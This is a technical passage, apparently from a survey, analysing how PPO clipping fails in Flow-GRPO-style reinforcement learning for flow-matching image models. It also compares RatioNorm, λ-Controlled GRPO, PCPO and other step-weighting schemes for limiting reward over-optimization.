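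Wang and colleagues' measurements show no ratios above 1 + ε, although they describe the problem as gradients from such ratios escaping clipping. At step 8, most high-reward images had probably become less likely than under the old policy, and PPO keeps the gradients from such images by design. As Ping and colleagues point out in *Flow-DPPO*, these gradients move the policy back towards the old one, while gradients from low-reward images with ratios below 1 move it further away. So clipping at the lower bound still restrains the policy at step 8, but only from one side.

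Clipping fails more clearly at the earlier steps, where neither bound has any effect. In the previous section's example, λ was 0.44 at t = 0.9, which puts 27% of the true ratios above 1.2. Ordinary PPO would remove the gradients of the high-reward images among them, but Flow-GRPO keeps those gradients because the averaged ratio practically never reaches 1.0001.

### What an over-optimized model predicts at each step

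Clip fractions describe the updates, but a trainer can also look at what the updates did to the model. At any point in generation, the current latent and the predicted velocity give an estimate of the finished image in a single jump:

estimate of x_0 = x_t − t·v_θ(x_t, t)

Wang and colleagues decoded these one-step predictions from the original model and an over-optimized one. At high-noise steps, the over-optimized model predicted simple, uniform pictures, typically showing the main subjects, such as a dog and a table, with little of the surrounding scene. It seemed to fix the layout too early. At low-noise steps, it had lost some of its ability to refine detail, and noise and artifacts remained at the end.

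The high-noise result fits the loss of variety in the images. Early in generation, the latent contains little information about the final image, so a good one-step prediction is close to an average over many possible scenes. A model that predicts one simple scene at this stage will produce a narrower range of images.

Wang and colleagues cite the damage at all stages as evidence that the missing upper clipping harms every step. This evidence is weak because all steps share one set of weights, so a harmful update at one step can damage predictions at the others. Over-optimization from any other cause could look the same. The comparison is also only visual and does not measure how much each step degraded.

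The method is still useful for monitoring. One-step predictions saved for a fixed set of prompts and starting noises would show whether layouts are becoming less varied or artifacts are growing, problems that a rising proxy reward can mask.

### Whether failed clipping causes over-optimization

In the SD3.5 runs, upper clipping was absent and the gold score fell as the proxy reward rose. The missing clipping is inferred to be the cause, because without it each batch moves the policy too far and the model learns to exploit flaws in the reward.

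The main evidence is that Wang and colleagues got higher gold scores at similar proxy rewards after restoring balanced clipping. However, they also reweighted the gradients across denoising steps and, on SD3.5 Medium, lowered the learning rate from 0.0003 to 0.0001. Either change could slow the policy's drift even without balanced clipping. In one of their ablations, a different reweighting of the uncorrected method made over-optimization begin much earlier, so gradient weights matter by themselves.

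Failed clipping also does not always cause severe over-optimization. Flow-GRPO used the same clipped ratio, but with its KL penalty it largely preserved image quality in text training. Wang and colleagues report that the main GRPO-Guard experiments left that penalty out, so the collapse they observed occurred without a KL penalty or working clipping.

Results from other models are mixed. Ping and colleagues compared GRPO-Guard with Flow-GRPO at the same learning rate, 0.0003. With SD3.5 Medium, GRPO-Guard preserved quality on unfamiliar prompts better than Flow-GRPO, but with two FLUX models it did worse. On the 9-billion-parameter FLUX.2 klein, trained on a single reward, GRPO-Guard's PickScore on those prompts ended at 18.45, compared with 20.84 for Flow-GRPO and 20.05 before training. Without clip fractions from these runs, it is unclear whether the correction restored clipping.

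Training with one update per batch would be a good test of whether failed clipping causes over-optimization. *Stepwise Credit Assignment for GRPO on Flow-Matching Models* (2026) notes that the method then reduces to a plain policy gradient with a KL penalty, regardless of ε. If such a run, with the penalty switched off, over-optimized as badly at the same proxy reward as a run with several updates per batch, failed clipping would not be necessary to explain the over-optimization. The opposite test would tighten only the upper clipping bound until it clipped perhaps a tenth of the high-reward samples, keeping everything else in Flow-GRPO fixed, including the learning rate.

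For now, failed clipping is a plausible contributor to over-optimization, but the published comparisons don't isolate its effect.

### An audit of the log-ratio on a small model

These diagnostics rely on the log-ratio formulas. *λ-Controlled GRPO* (Wang et al.) tested whether those formulas hold in real training code, using a tiny debugging version of Stable Diffusion 3. The reward was how well the image compressed as a JPEG. Each run used eight denoising steps and lasted 50 epochs. In each epoch, the model generated 32 images and trained on them five times, in batches of eight. The published figures are averages over the last 50 updates of three runs with different random seeds.

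They also trained a second version with a rule called λ-z clipping. This rule standardizes each log-ratio by its predicted mean and variance, cuts off extreme values, and converts the result back to a log-ratio. At the last denoising step, the predictions and measurements were:

| | Predicted | Measured |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline, mean log-ratio | −0.00271 | −0.00269 |
| Baseline, variance | 3.3 × 10⁻⁷ | 7.3 × 10⁻⁷ |
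| λ-z clipping, mean log-ratio | −0.000050 | −0.000041 |
| λ-z clipping, variance | 6.1 × 10⁻⁹ | 8.8 × 10⁻⁹ |

The baseline prediction for the mean, calculated from a path variance of 0.0054 (already divided by the number of coordinates), is correct to within 1%. This match mainly shows that the code computes both quantities consistently and that the noise term averages out, because the log-ratio formula is just algebra once the two policies' means are known.

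The baseline variance is 2.2 times the prediction, but the prediction omits differences between latents. These differences add a quarter of the variance of λ/D, so they would account for the missing 4.0 × 10⁻⁷ if λ/D had a standard deviation of about 0.0013, or 23% of its average. That much variation across prompts and latents is quite plausible, but the paper doesn't report it. For the same explanation to hold in the run with λ-z clipping, the standard deviation would have to be as large as the average, which is possible only if λ varies a great deal between latents.

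Reusing the images could also explain the excess. The runs trained on each image five times, so the policy could adapt to the noise drawn for that image. That would raise the log-ratios of high-reward images and lower those of low-reward ones, widening the distribution while leaving its mean nearly unchanged. An average shift of 1.1 standard deviations in each direction would account for the whole excess in the baseline. The policy's movement needs very little alignment with an image's noise to produce this shift. With about 16,400 coordinates, moving exactly along the noise would shift the log-ratio by about 128 standard deviations.

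Adding half of each sample's own λ/D to its log-ratio could distinguish the two explanations, because it removes the differences between latents. The variance should fall to 3.3 × 10⁻⁷ if those differences caused the excess, and stay near 7.3 × 10⁻⁷ if reuse did. If reuse is the cause, the adjusted log-ratios should also average above zero for high-reward images and below zero for low-reward ones.

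The usual effective sample size can also be very misleading. In the audit, the reported value was 99.99993% of the batch, which is what the mean-reduced ratio gives. The true λ was about 89, so with correctly computed weights a single image would dominate almost any batch.

λ-z clipping cut λ/D at the last step from 0.0054 to 0.0001, while the reward hardly changed (−0.0081 without it and −0.0082 with it). The audit therefore supports the formulas, and shows that a trainer can reduce λ, but it does not show that doing so improves the images.

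### Clip fractions near 100% on FLUX.1-dev

The same paper includes larger runs with far more clipping than those in GRPO-Guard. When Wang and colleagues trained FLUX.1-dev with an untuned version of Flow-GRPO, the clip fraction over the 50 updates before the selected checkpoint averaged 0.961 with PickScore as the reward, 0.965 for text rendering and 0.990 for GenEval. In GRPO-Guard's SD3.5 runs, large-scale clipping occurred at only one of about eight denoising steps, so the average clip fraction could hardly exceed 0.13.

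Counting rules are unlikely to explain this. If the FLUX figures counted only the gradients that clipping removes, a left shift alone would produce values near 0.5, because high-reward images below the lower bound keep their gradients. Values of 0.96 or more suggest that the code counts every ratio outside the clip range, as GRPO-Guard does. Averaging over steps doesn't explain it either, because an average of 0.99 requires a high clip fraction at nearly every step.

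A narrower clip range or a larger policy change could produce such values. With ε = 0.0001, 97% of ratios lie below the lower bound when λ is 36. Under Flow-GRPO's schedule, the velocity change would have to be nine times larger at the noisy step t = 0.9 than at t = 0.1 for λ to reach 36 at both. In the small-model audit, the reported clip fraction at the last step was only 0.117, although ε = 0.0001 would have put more than 99% of that step's ratios below the bound. That audit must have used a wider range or counted clipping differently, so clip fractions are hard to compare even within this one paper.

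The first update on each batch is stronger evidence. If its ratios are all exactly 1, none are clipped, so the clip fraction averaged over n updates per batch can't exceed 1 − 1/n. That limit is 0.5 for two updates and 0.75 for four. An average of 0.961 would require at least 26 updates per batch, and 0.990 at least 100. Unless the runs reused their images that many times or left the first update out of the average, many ratios must have differed from 1 before the policy changed.

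Rounding could cause this. Liu and colleagues write in the instructions for the official Flow-GRPO code that FLUX can't produce valid images in fp16 and has to run in the less precise bf16, and that a different batch size during training can slightly change a model's output. Such a discrepancy shifts the ratio to the left, just as a real policy change would. With Flow-GRPO's schedule, a step size of 0.1 and ε = 0.0001, a typical velocity error of 0.008 per coordinate, about the gap between neighboring bf16 numbers from 1 to 2, pushes the average ratio to the lower bound at t = 0.1. But at t = 0.9 the error would have to be about 0.075, so rounding explains high clip fractions at low noise more easily than high clip fractions at every step.

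The left shift is probably not the only cause of the high clip fractions, because RatioNorm removes it and still had fractions of 0.888 to 0.964 in the same set of runs. This suggests a cause the two methods shared, such as rounding, heavy reuse of images or clip ranges that were too narrow. λ-Controlled GRPO had fractions of 0.06 to 0.10, but Wang and colleagues caution that these aren't directly comparable because the method rescales the ratio before clipping. High clip fractions also did not necessarily mean poor results, since Flow-GRPO scored 0.8430 on PickScore and λ-Controlled GRPO scored 0.8429.

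We can't tell from the published averages which explanation is right, because they combine all the steps, both bounds and all the updates. The ratios at the first update would show whether a numerical mismatch was involved. If those ratios were exactly 1, the fractions clipped at the upper and lower bounds at each step would show whether the policy had really moved that far throughout generation.

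## Normalizing the ratio before clipping

One clip range can work at some denoising steps and fail at others. In *GRPO-Guard*, Wang and colleagues address this with RatioNorm, which changes the ratio at each step so that a single clip range can work for all steps. They considered giving each step its own range but rejected this because a trainer would have to tune a value for every step and repeat the search for each new model and task.

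### Separate clip ranges

The extra tuning is a weak objection, because the ranges don't have to be set independently. *Diffusion Policy Policy Optimization* (2024), which trains robot controllers that generate their actions by denoising, sets all its ranges with one exponential schedule. The range at one end of the denoising process is a tenth of the range at the other, so the schedule adds only one number to tune, and it made training more stable on manipulation tasks. (In the paper's text the earlier steps get the wider range, but in its formula the final step does.) Flow-GRPO could base its schedule on the sampler's noise scale, w = σ_t·√h, because the spread of the log-ratio is inversely proportional to w for a given displacement of the mean.

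The left shift is a harder problem for separate ranges. At λ = 36, the value at t = 0.1 in the earlier example, only about one ratio in 740 exceeds 1, so an upper bound that clipped the highest sixth of the ratios would have to lie below 1. The shift also grows as the policy moves, so bounds that suit the second update on a batch would be wrong for the fourth.

### The RatioNorm procedure

RatioNorm removes the shift from each sample before clipping:

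1. While generating the images, store the old policy's mean μ_old at every step, along with the latent and its log-probability.
2. During training, run the current network on the same latent to get μ_θ, and compute the mean-reduced log-ratio as usual.
3. Add ‖μ_θ − μ_old‖²/(2w²D), which is the size of the left shift.
4. Multiply the result by the noise scale w.
5. Exponentiate, and use the result in PPO's clipped objective in place of the ratio.

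With d for the displacement μ_θ − μ_old and z for the sampler's noise, the stored log-ratio is

log ρ = (z·d)/(wD) − ‖d‖²/(2w²D)

Step 3 cancels the second term and leaves (z·d)/(wD). Step 4 cancels the w:

log ρ̂ = (z·d)/D

Only the product of the displacement and the sampled noise remains. It is positive if the policy has moved towards that noise and negative if it has moved away. If the movement is independent of the noise, log ρ̂ has mean zero and standard deviation ‖d‖/D, so equal shares of the samples cross the upper and lower bounds.

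The term added in step 3 has to be summed or averaged over the latent's coordinates in the same way as the log-ratio. Wang and colleagues sum both quantities in their formulas, while the verl-omni version of their method averages both. At λ = 36, adding the summed term, 18, to an averaged log-ratio would put every ratio near 3.8 instead of near 1 after step 4, with w = 0.074.

The verl-omni documentation also misleadingly describes the added term as a penalty on the drift of the policy's mean. For a high-reward image, the original log-ratio already contains such a penalty, −‖d‖²/(2w²D), and RatioNorm removes it.

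A single sample shows how much the procedure can change. In this example, Flow-GRPO is at t = 0.1 with a step size of 0.1, so w = 0.074, and the latent has 65,536 coordinates. λ is 36, which makes the displacement ‖d‖ = 0.443, and the noise along the direction of movement is u = 1.5 standard deviations.

| Stage | Value |
|---|---|
| Noise term, (z·d)/(wD) | +0.000137 |
| Left shift | −0.000275 |
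| Stored log-ratio | −0.000137 |
| After adding back the shift | +0.000137 |
| After multiplying by w | +0.0000101 |

Flow-GRPO's ratio is 0.99986, below its lower bound of 0.9999. RatioNorm's ratio is 1.0000101, above the upper bound of 1.000002 that Wang and colleagues use with it. If the image had a high reward, Flow-GRPO would keep its gradient at this step and RatioNorm would remove it. If the image had a low reward, the opposite would happen.

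### Correcting only the mean

Wang and colleagues also tested an intermediate version that stops after step 3. It balances the two bounds, but the spread of the log-ratio is still √λ/D, which varies with the noise schedule. They found that ratios at high-noise steps still rarely reached the clip bounds, so high-reward images kept their full gradients at those steps. In their ablation, this version slowed the decline in quality, and the full RatioNorm slowed it further.

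The calculation for Flow-GRPO in the earlier example, with a step size of 0.1 and the same velocity change at every step, gives the same pattern. The first two methods use ε = 0.0001 and RatioNorm uses ε = 0.000002:

| Time t | λ | Uncorrected: above / below | Mean only: each bound | RatioNorm: each bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.44 | practically none / practically none | practically none | 38% |
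| 0.5 | 4 | 0.001% / 1.1% | 0.05% | 38% |
| 0.1 | 36 | 0.002% / 97% | 14% | 38% |

RatioNorm's shares are equal because the same velocity change shifts the mean by the same distance at every time under Flow-GRPO's noise schedule. The 38% figure depends on the clip range and how far the policy has moved.

### What the new clip range bounds

The original log-ratio measures the displacement relative to the noise. RatioNorm multiplies by w, which expresses the displacement in the units of the latent. A trainer could get the same clipping decisions by leaving out step 4 and applying a range of ε/w to the centred log-ratio. RatioNorm is therefore a form of per-step clipping whose ranges come from the noise schedule.

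Two steps with the same KL divergence between the old and current policies can therefore have very different clip fractions. Suppose the noise scale is 0.3 at one step and 0.1 at another, and the KL divergence is 0.5 at both. Then λ = 1 at both steps, and the displacements ‖d‖ are 0.3 and 0.1. With ε = 0.000002 and 65,536 coordinates, a sample crosses the upper bound if u exceeds 0.131/‖d‖, which is 0.44 at the first step and 1.31 at the second. As a result, 33% of samples cross each bound at the first step, compared with 9.5% at the second. Without step 4, these shares would be equal.

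Conversely, a displacement of 0.1 at both steps gives equal clip fractions, although the KL divergence is 0.056 at the noisier step and 0.5 at the other. The gap is wider in Flow-GRPO. With a step size of 0.1, a sixth of the samples cross each bound at a KL divergence of about 0.02 when t = 0.9 and about 1.6 when t = 0.1. RatioNorm tightens clipping at high noise and allows much larger changes in the step's distribution at low noise.

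Whether this is desirable depends on what clipping is meant to protect. The theory behind PPO limits the divergence between policies, which favours measuring displacement relative to the noise. But the noise mainly serves exploration, and a finished model can run without it. For example, the verl-omni training script for Wang and colleagues' method sets the noise to zero when generating validation images. Without noise, a velocity change moves the latent by −h·Δv, whatever the noise was during training. Under Flow-GRPO's schedule, the displacement d is 1.245 times this movement, so RatioNorm's units match the effect on the images people will see.

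The comparison between the mean-only version and the full RatioNorm is the closest thing to a test, and its result favoured latent units. It doesn't settle the question, because multiplying by w also changes the size of the gradient at each step.

### Where the spread remains uneven

RatioNorm's standard deviation is proportional to the displacement ‖d‖, so it still depends on the step size and on how much the network's prediction has changed. The dependence on the prediction is reasonable, because clipping should act more often where the policy has moved further. The dependence on step size comes from the choice of time grid. On the warped grid described earlier, the last step is about six times as long as the second, so the same velocity change produces about six times the spread. This is still an improvement for Flow-GRPO, where the uncorrected spread differs by a factor of 22.

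The normalization should help DanceGRPO less because its noise level σ_t is constant. With equal steps, w is also constant, so multiplying by it is equivalent to changing the clip range, and only the recentring corrects the ratio. With unequal steps, multiplying by w makes the spread less even, because the spread becomes proportional to h instead of √h. Between the second and last steps of the warped grid, the difference in spread grows from a factor of 2.8 to a factor of 6.9. DanceGRPO users with a warped grid might therefore do better with the mean-only version, although Wang and colleagues ran that ablation only on Flow-GRPO.

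GRPO-Guard also divides the loss by the step size, but it does so after clipping, which leaves the clipping decisions unchanged.

### Stale samples

RatioNorm's output is no longer a likelihood ratio, so it can't correct exactly for the fact that an older policy generated the images.

In the earlier one-dimensional example, the old mean is 0.50, the current mean is 0.51 and the noise has a standard deviation of 0.1. Weighting the old samples by the true ratio gives an average of 0.51, which matches the current mean. Weighting them by RatioNorm's exp(z·d) gives 0.501, only a tenth of the necessary correction. The mean-only weights give 0.51 once they are rescaled to average 1, so for a single latent they are wrong only by a constant factor.

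Averaging over coordinates had already removed nearly all of this correction from Flow-GRPO, so RatioNorm loses very little. Wang and colleagues note that RatioNorm's ratios, like the original ones, are so close to 1 that they have a negligible direct effect on the gradient.

Clipping doesn't need a true likelihood ratio. *Distribution-Based Regularization for Reward Fine-Tuning Diffusion and Flow Models* (2026) cites work by Huang and colleagues showing that PPO's clipped objective is a hinge loss, which becomes flat once r − 1 passes a threshold. Other functions that change sign at r = 1, such as log r, can replace r − 1.

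This result covers only part of RatioNorm. Averaging over coordinates and multiplying by w preserve the sign of log r, but recentring makes every log-ratio between −λ/2 and 0 positive. That affects 2% of samples at λ = 0.01, 19% at λ = 1 and half at λ = 36. This happens to the sample worked through above. Its true ratio is about 1/8,000, so the current policy is far less likely than the old one to take that step, yet RatioNorm treats the step as having become too likely.

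The gradients explain why this can still be right. In *Flow-DPPO*, Ping and colleagues calculate how one gradient step on an ordinary ratio changes the divergence between the policies. That gradient moves the mean along A·(wz − d), where A is the advantage. If the sample has a high reward, this pulls the policy back towards the old one, so Flow-GRPO correctly keeps the gradient. RatioNorm's gradient lacks the −d term and moves the mean along A·z. For the same sample, it would push the policy further away, so RatioNorm correctly removes it. More generally, a high-reward sample pushes the mean further from the old one under RatioNorm exactly when z·d is positive, which is when the normalized ratio exceeds 1.

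The argument assumes the mean at one latent can move independently, but in a real network all latents share the same weights. It also requires the gradient to pass through the term added in step 3, as it does in the verl-omni code. If an implementation treats that term as a constant, the gradient again points along A·(wz − d), and clipping can remove updates that would have brought the policy back.

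### Whether RatioNorm treats only a symptom

The papers that propose the two later correction methods both criticize RatioNorm. In *λ-Controlled GRPO*, Wang and colleagues call it a "symptom-level" correction because it recentres measured ratios after instability appears and does not predict or limit the underlying path variance. Ping and colleagues object that the recentred ratio is still a noisy single-sample estimate of how far the policy has moved.

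RatioNorm corrects the shift by adding λ/(2D), which it computes for each sample from the two policies' means rather than from the measured ratios, so the first criticism is partly mistaken. *λ-Controlled GRPO* starts by adding the same term. Unlike RatioNorm, it then divides by the predicted spread and reduces the weight of steps where λ exceeds a budget.

RatioNorm has no such budget, which is the stronger part of the criticism. When Wang and colleagues trained Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium on PickScore with RatioNorm, the average of λ/D over the late steps rose to about 0.007 by training step 80, or 3.4 times the budget they set for their own method. The validation PickScore fell from 0.8325 at step 40 to 0.8126 at step 80. This is consistent with RatioNorm's tolerance for large KL divergences at low noise. However, the experiment was small and used a single GPU, and it does not establish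 a causal link between the rise in λ and the fall in reward. In their text-rendering comparison, they listed a late-step figure of 0.0 for RatioNorm's selected checkpoint.

Ping and colleagues are right that chance affects which samples RatioNorm clips. If two high-reward images have the same displacement, one with u = 2 may lose its gradient while another with u = 0.1 keeps it. But the part of RatioNorm's gradient that points along the displacement is proportional to A·u, so for a given advantage, the high-reward images that aren't clipped are those that move the policy outward least or move it back. The value of u at which clipping begins also falls as the displacement grows. The noise in the ratio therefore does less harm in RatioNorm than Ping and colleagues suggest, although clipping still can't guarantee that the divergence stays below any particular value.

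*Flow-DPPO* also reports experiments that give RatioNorm some support. When Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium was trained only on GenEval2, a newer version of the GenEval test, GRPO-Guard scored 85.8, compared with 78.9 for Flow-DPPO and 56.6 for Flow-GRPO. Flow-DPPO preserved quality better on unfamiliar prompts, with a PickScore of 20.45 against GRPO-Guard's 19.94. GRPO-Guard also reweights gradients, so its result can't be attributed to RatioNorm alone.

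The dispute is partly about which problem's root cause GRPO-Guard addresses. Wang and colleagues say on their project page that it "tackles the root cause" of reward hacking. RatioNorm does remove the direct cause of the imbalance between the two clipping bounds. But they acknowledge in their paper that it cannot eliminate reward hacking caused by flaws in the reward model, and they suggest larger, more comprehensive reward models as the next step. The critics' methods have the same limit because they control how far the policy moves in each update and leave the reward unchanged.

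## Reweighting gradients across denoising steps

RatioNorm multiplies the log-ratio by the noise scale w to even out clipping. The same multiplication changes how much each denoising step contributes to an update. In Flow-GRPO these contributions are very uneven, and low-noise steps contribute the most.

### The size of the gradient at each step

Without clipping, one denoising step of one image adds r·A to the objective. The gradient of this term with respect to the network's weights is r·A·∇log r. Only the current policy's mean depends on the weights, so

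∇log r = (x_s − μ_θ)·∇μ_θ / w²

The sample lies wz − d away from the current mean, where z is the sampler's noise and d is the displacement of the mean since sampling. The mean depends on the weights through the predicted velocity:

∇μ_θ = −h·B·∇v_θ, with B = 1 + σ_t²·(1 − t)/(2t)

Combining the two and using w² = σ_t²·h gives

∇(r·A) = −r·A · [B·(wz − d)/σ_t²] · ∇v_θ

At the first update after sampling, r = 1 and d = 0, which leaves

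∇(r·A) = −A · (B·√h/σ_t) · z·∇v_θ

The noise z has the same distribution at every step, so the factor B·√h/σ_t sets the relative size of the gradient. (Averaging the log-density over coordinates divides every step's gradient by the same number, D.) Under Flow-GRPO's noise schedule the factor becomes

(1/a + a/2)·√(h·(1 − t)/t)

With equal step sizes, the gradient scale is nine times larger at t = 0.1 than at t = 0.9. The Gaussian is narrower at low noise and its log-density is steeper, so moving its mean by a given distance changes a sample's log-probability more. *λ-Controlled GRPO* (Wang et al.) gives the same explanation for large gradients at low noise.

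The path variance λ is ‖Δv‖² multiplied by the square of this factor, so the same factor causes both the uneven gradients and the uneven spread of the ratios.

The formula predicts a range similar to the 20-fold variation that Wang and colleagues measured in *GRPO-Guard*. On the warped ten-step grid described earlier, the factor is 12 times its second-step value at the next-to-last step and 22 times that value at the last. With both of GRPO-Guard's corrections, the formula gives the same factor at every step, so the remaining 2.5-fold measured variation probably comes from ∇v_θ, the sensitivity of the network's prediction to its weights.

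### Four ways to weight the steps

*TempFlow-GRPO* (He, Fu and colleagues, 2025) multiplies each step's loss by the noise scale w = σ_t·√h, rescaled so that the weights average 1. *GRPO-Guard* (Wang and colleagues) gets a similar effect from RatioNorm, then multiplies the loss by 1/h. The verl-omni implementation of GRPO-Guard writes this weight as 1/(√−dt)², which equals 1/h.

The gradient factors below leave out A, the ratio and the rescaling of He and colleagues' weights:

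| Method | At any update | Size at the first update |
|---|---|---|
| Flow-GRPO | B·(wz − d)/σ_t² | B·√h/σ_t |
| Flow-GRPO with TempFlow-GRPO's weight | B·√h·(wz − d)/σ_t | B·h |
| RatioNorm | B·h·z | B·h |
| RatioNorm with the weight 1/h | B·z | B |

Take three steps from a longer run, starting at t = 0.9, 0.5 and 0.2, with step sizes of 0.05, 0.1 and 0.2. Flow-GRPO's noise levels at these times are 2.1, 0.7 and 0.35, and B is 1.245 throughout. At the first update, the factors are:

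| Flow-GRPO sampler | t = 0.9 | t = 0.5 | t = 0.2 | Largest ÷ smallest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 0.133 | 0.562 | 1.591 | 12 |
| TempFlow-GRPO's weight | 0.062 | 0.125 | 0.249 | 4 |
| RatioNorm | 0.062 | 0.125 | 0.249 | 4 |
| RatioNorm with 1/h | 1.245 | 1.245 | 1.245 | 1 |

The second and third rows are identical because d is zero at the first update, so multiplying the baseline gradient by w gives exactly RatioNorm's gradient. In a run with one update per batch, clipping has no effect and the two weightings differ only by a common factor.

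The gradients of TempFlow-GRPO and RatioNorm differ once the policy has moved, because TempFlow-GRPO keeps the −d term that RatioNorm removes. At λ = 36, they still point in nearly the same direction, because d/w has a length of 6 while the noise in a 65,536-coordinate latent has a length of about 256. They differ mainly along the direction in which the policy moved, where the noise is typically only about 1. TempFlow-GRPO also clips the original ratio, so its clipping remains lopsided.

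After RatioNorm, the gradients differ across denoising steps only through the step size h, so the 1/h weight matters only when the steps are uneven. On an evenly spaced grid, RatioNorm alone equalizes Flow-GRPO's gradients, and so does TempFlow-GRPO's weight at the first update, as He and colleagues note.

### DanceGRPO's weights

DanceGRPO's constant noise level, η = 0.3, gives a different pattern. The baseline factor is B·√h/η, and B now changes with time, though only from 1.005 to 1.18 in the example:

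| DanceGRPO sampler | t = 0.9 | t = 0.5 | t = 0.2 | Largest ÷ smallest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 0.749 | 1.102 | 1.759 | 2.3 |
| RatioNorm | 0.050 | 0.105 | 0.236 | 4.7 |
| RatioNorm with 1/h | 1.005 | 1.045 | 1.180 | 1.2 |
| RatioNorm with 1/(B·h) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

RatioNorm alone gives still more weight to long steps, so it makes the gradients less even here, just as it makes the ratios less even on a warped grid. DanceGRPO therefore needs the step-size weight on an uneven grid.

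GRPO-Guard gives DanceGRPO's weight as B/h, but equal gradients require 1/(B·h). The printed weight would leave a factor of B² in the gradients, which varies 1.4-fold in this example, slightly more than if the weight ignored B altogether. The error would be serious only very close to the finished image. At t = 0.02, for example, B is 3.2 and B² is 10. It may be a misprint, but the weight is worth checking before implementing the method.

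### The case for favouring early steps

He and colleagues justify their weight with an experiment on how noise at different denoising steps affects the reward. For 200 prompts, they generated groups of 24 images, adding noise at only one step and keeping the rest deterministic. The spread of PickScore within a group was greatest when they added noise in the first three steps and close to zero when they added it near the end. This spread closely followed the sampler's noise level. They concluded that early steps offer more to learn from, so the loss should give them more weight.

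They also train with this procedure, which they call trajectory branching. A deterministic run splits at one step into several images with different noise, so differences in reward can be attributed to that step. This gives a stronger reason to use the weight w. Each group's rewards are divided by that group's standard deviation, so a late step with tiny differences in reward produces advantages as large as those of an early step with big ones. He and colleagues calculate that the average of z·A has length 1 at every step. Since the spread of rewards is roughly proportional to w, multiplying by w restores much of the information that the division removed.

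Ordinary Flow-GRPO does not have this problem, because all the steps of an image share one advantage. Extending He and colleagues' calculation to shared advantages gives an average of z·A that is proportional to both w and the reward's sensitivity at that step. The factor of w cancels the 1/w in the gradient factor. Averaged over many images, the unweighted gradient therefore has the right proportions across steps for raising the expected reward, at least when the noise is small enough for the calculation to hold. The excess at low-noise steps is mostly random variation. Weighting by w reduces this variation, but it also gives early steps more influence on the average update.

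Reducing the variation may be worth the tilt. After 1,200 training steps, Flow-GRPO scored 0.92 on GenEval with He and colleagues' weight and 0.82 without it. Their full method, which also uses branching and compares images that share starting noise, reached 0.97 after 3,800 steps, compared with 0.88 for Flow-GRPO. These scores use the same reward as training, so they are evidence of faster learning but can't be used to tell whether the model over-optimized. *Reward Score Matching* (2026), which describes many of these methods in a common framework, classifies the weight as heuristic.

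### The case for equal steps

In *GRPO-Guard*, Wang and colleagues object that He and colleagues' weight still leaves a gradient proportional to h, so some steps can dominate and the policy may overfit to a single noise level. Their own 1/h weight is meant to prevent this by giving every step an equal gradient. In their ablation, He and colleagues' weight sped up training but also led to earlier over-optimization.

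TempFlow-GRPO and GRPO-Guard differ less than they seem to, because both shift weight towards early steps. In the three-step Flow-GRPO example, TempFlow-GRPO's weight is three times larger at t = 0.9 than at t = 0.2. GRPO-Guard's RatioNorm and 1/h weight together multiply the baseline gradient by w/h, which is 12 times larger at t = 0.9 than at t = 0.2. GRPO-Guard therefore favours early steps more strongly than TempFlow-GRPO, even though TempFlow-GRPO was designed to favour them. After TempFlow-GRPO's correction, the late step still has four times the gradient of the early one.

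Equal treatment of steps also isn't equal treatment of noise levels. The warped ten-step grid puts five of its steps between t = 1 and t = 0.75. These shares of the summed gradient factors show the effect:

| Weighting on the warped grid | First five steps (t = 1 to 0.75) | Last step (t = 0.25 to 0) |
|---|---|---|
| Flow-GRPO baseline | 14% | 36% |
| Proportional to h | 25% | 25% |
| Equal for every step | 50% | 10% |

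Equal weighting gives half of the total weight to the noisiest quarter of the time range because the sampler takes half of its steps there, so a different grid would change that share. If each step is weighted in proportion to its size h, the share of any stretch of time depends only on its length on any grid.

### PCPO and proportional credit

Lee and Ye (2025), in *PCPO* (Proportionate Credit Policy Optimization), argue that each step's weight should be proportional to h, so that a step covering twice as much of the denoising process receives twice the credit. They attribute unstable training to uneven credit across steps. They see the factor B·√h/σ_t as a by-product of the noise schedule, unrelated to how much the step contributed to the image.

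For older diffusion models, Lee and Ye adjust the sampler's noise to equalize the factors. Doing this for flow models would require drastic changes to the noise or the time grid, so they reweight the loss instead. The new factor is proportional to h, and the total over all steps stays the same. For Flow-GRPO, this gives the same balance across steps as TempFlow-GRPO's weight at the first update, because B is constant. Lee and Ye suggest that being proportional to h is the real reason TempFlow-GRPO's weight works.

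The two explanations imply opposite changes to DanceGRPO's weighting. Its original factor is roughly proportional to √h, so short, high-noise steps already receive more than a proportional share of the credit. Proportional weighting moves credit towards the long, low-noise steps, whereas a rule that favoured exploration would move it towards the short, high-noise ones. When FLUX.1-dev was trained on HPSv2.1, a human-preference score, PCPO reached a reward of 0.36 in 148 epochs, compared with 209 for DanceGRPO. Across the four main comparisons in the PCPO paper, the baseline needed 25% to 41% more epochs to reach the same reward.

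PCPO also preserved image quality better. On FLUX, the Fréchet inception distance from the original model's images was 40.4 for PCPO and 46.2 for DanceGRPO, even though PCPO's checkpoint had the higher reward. Human raters preferred PCPO's images to those from both an earlier and a later DanceGRPO checkpoint. In smaller runs with Flow-GRPO on Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, PCPO achieved higher rewards with less divergence from the reference model.

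These gains don't come from reweighting alone. PCPO also replaces r − 1 with log r in the objective and calculates log r from the difference between the two policies' predictions, which avoids a rounding problem. Lee and Ye found that ratios that should have been exactly 1 typically averaged 0.99997 to 0.99998, an error of up to 30% of their clip range of 0.0001. But when they added the changes one at a time to DDPO, an earlier PPO-style method for diffusion models, the weighting sped up training the most.

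Lee and Ye tested the balance that GRPO-Guard aims for by giving every step in DanceGRPO the same factor. The reward rose slightly faster at first but ended lower than with the ordinary weights. GRPO-Guard, however, matched DanceGRPO's final training rewards on the same model. The experiments used different rewards, and only GRPO-Guard also normalized the ratio. Lee and Ye also tracked only the training reward in this test, so equal weights might still have preserved quality better. Without a comparison of equal and proportional weights under the same clipping rule, neither has a clear advantage.

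### Why reweighting cannot replace clipping

A denoising step's weight scales the gradients of all images at that step from the first update on a batch, however far the policy has moved. Clipping removes the gradients of individual images, and only after the policy has moved, so it has no effect on the first update.

Reweighting can still affect clipping indirectly. A smaller gradient at a low-noise step usually means less movement there, so fewer ratios leave the clip range at the next update. Lee and Ye saw consistently lower clip fractions with PCPO, though the rounding fix probably contributed. But a fixed weight doesn't limit how far the policy can move. If successive updates keep moving it in the same direction, a smaller weight only delays the point at which it has moved too far. The budget in *λ-Controlled GRPO* is closer to a limit because it responds to the measured λ.

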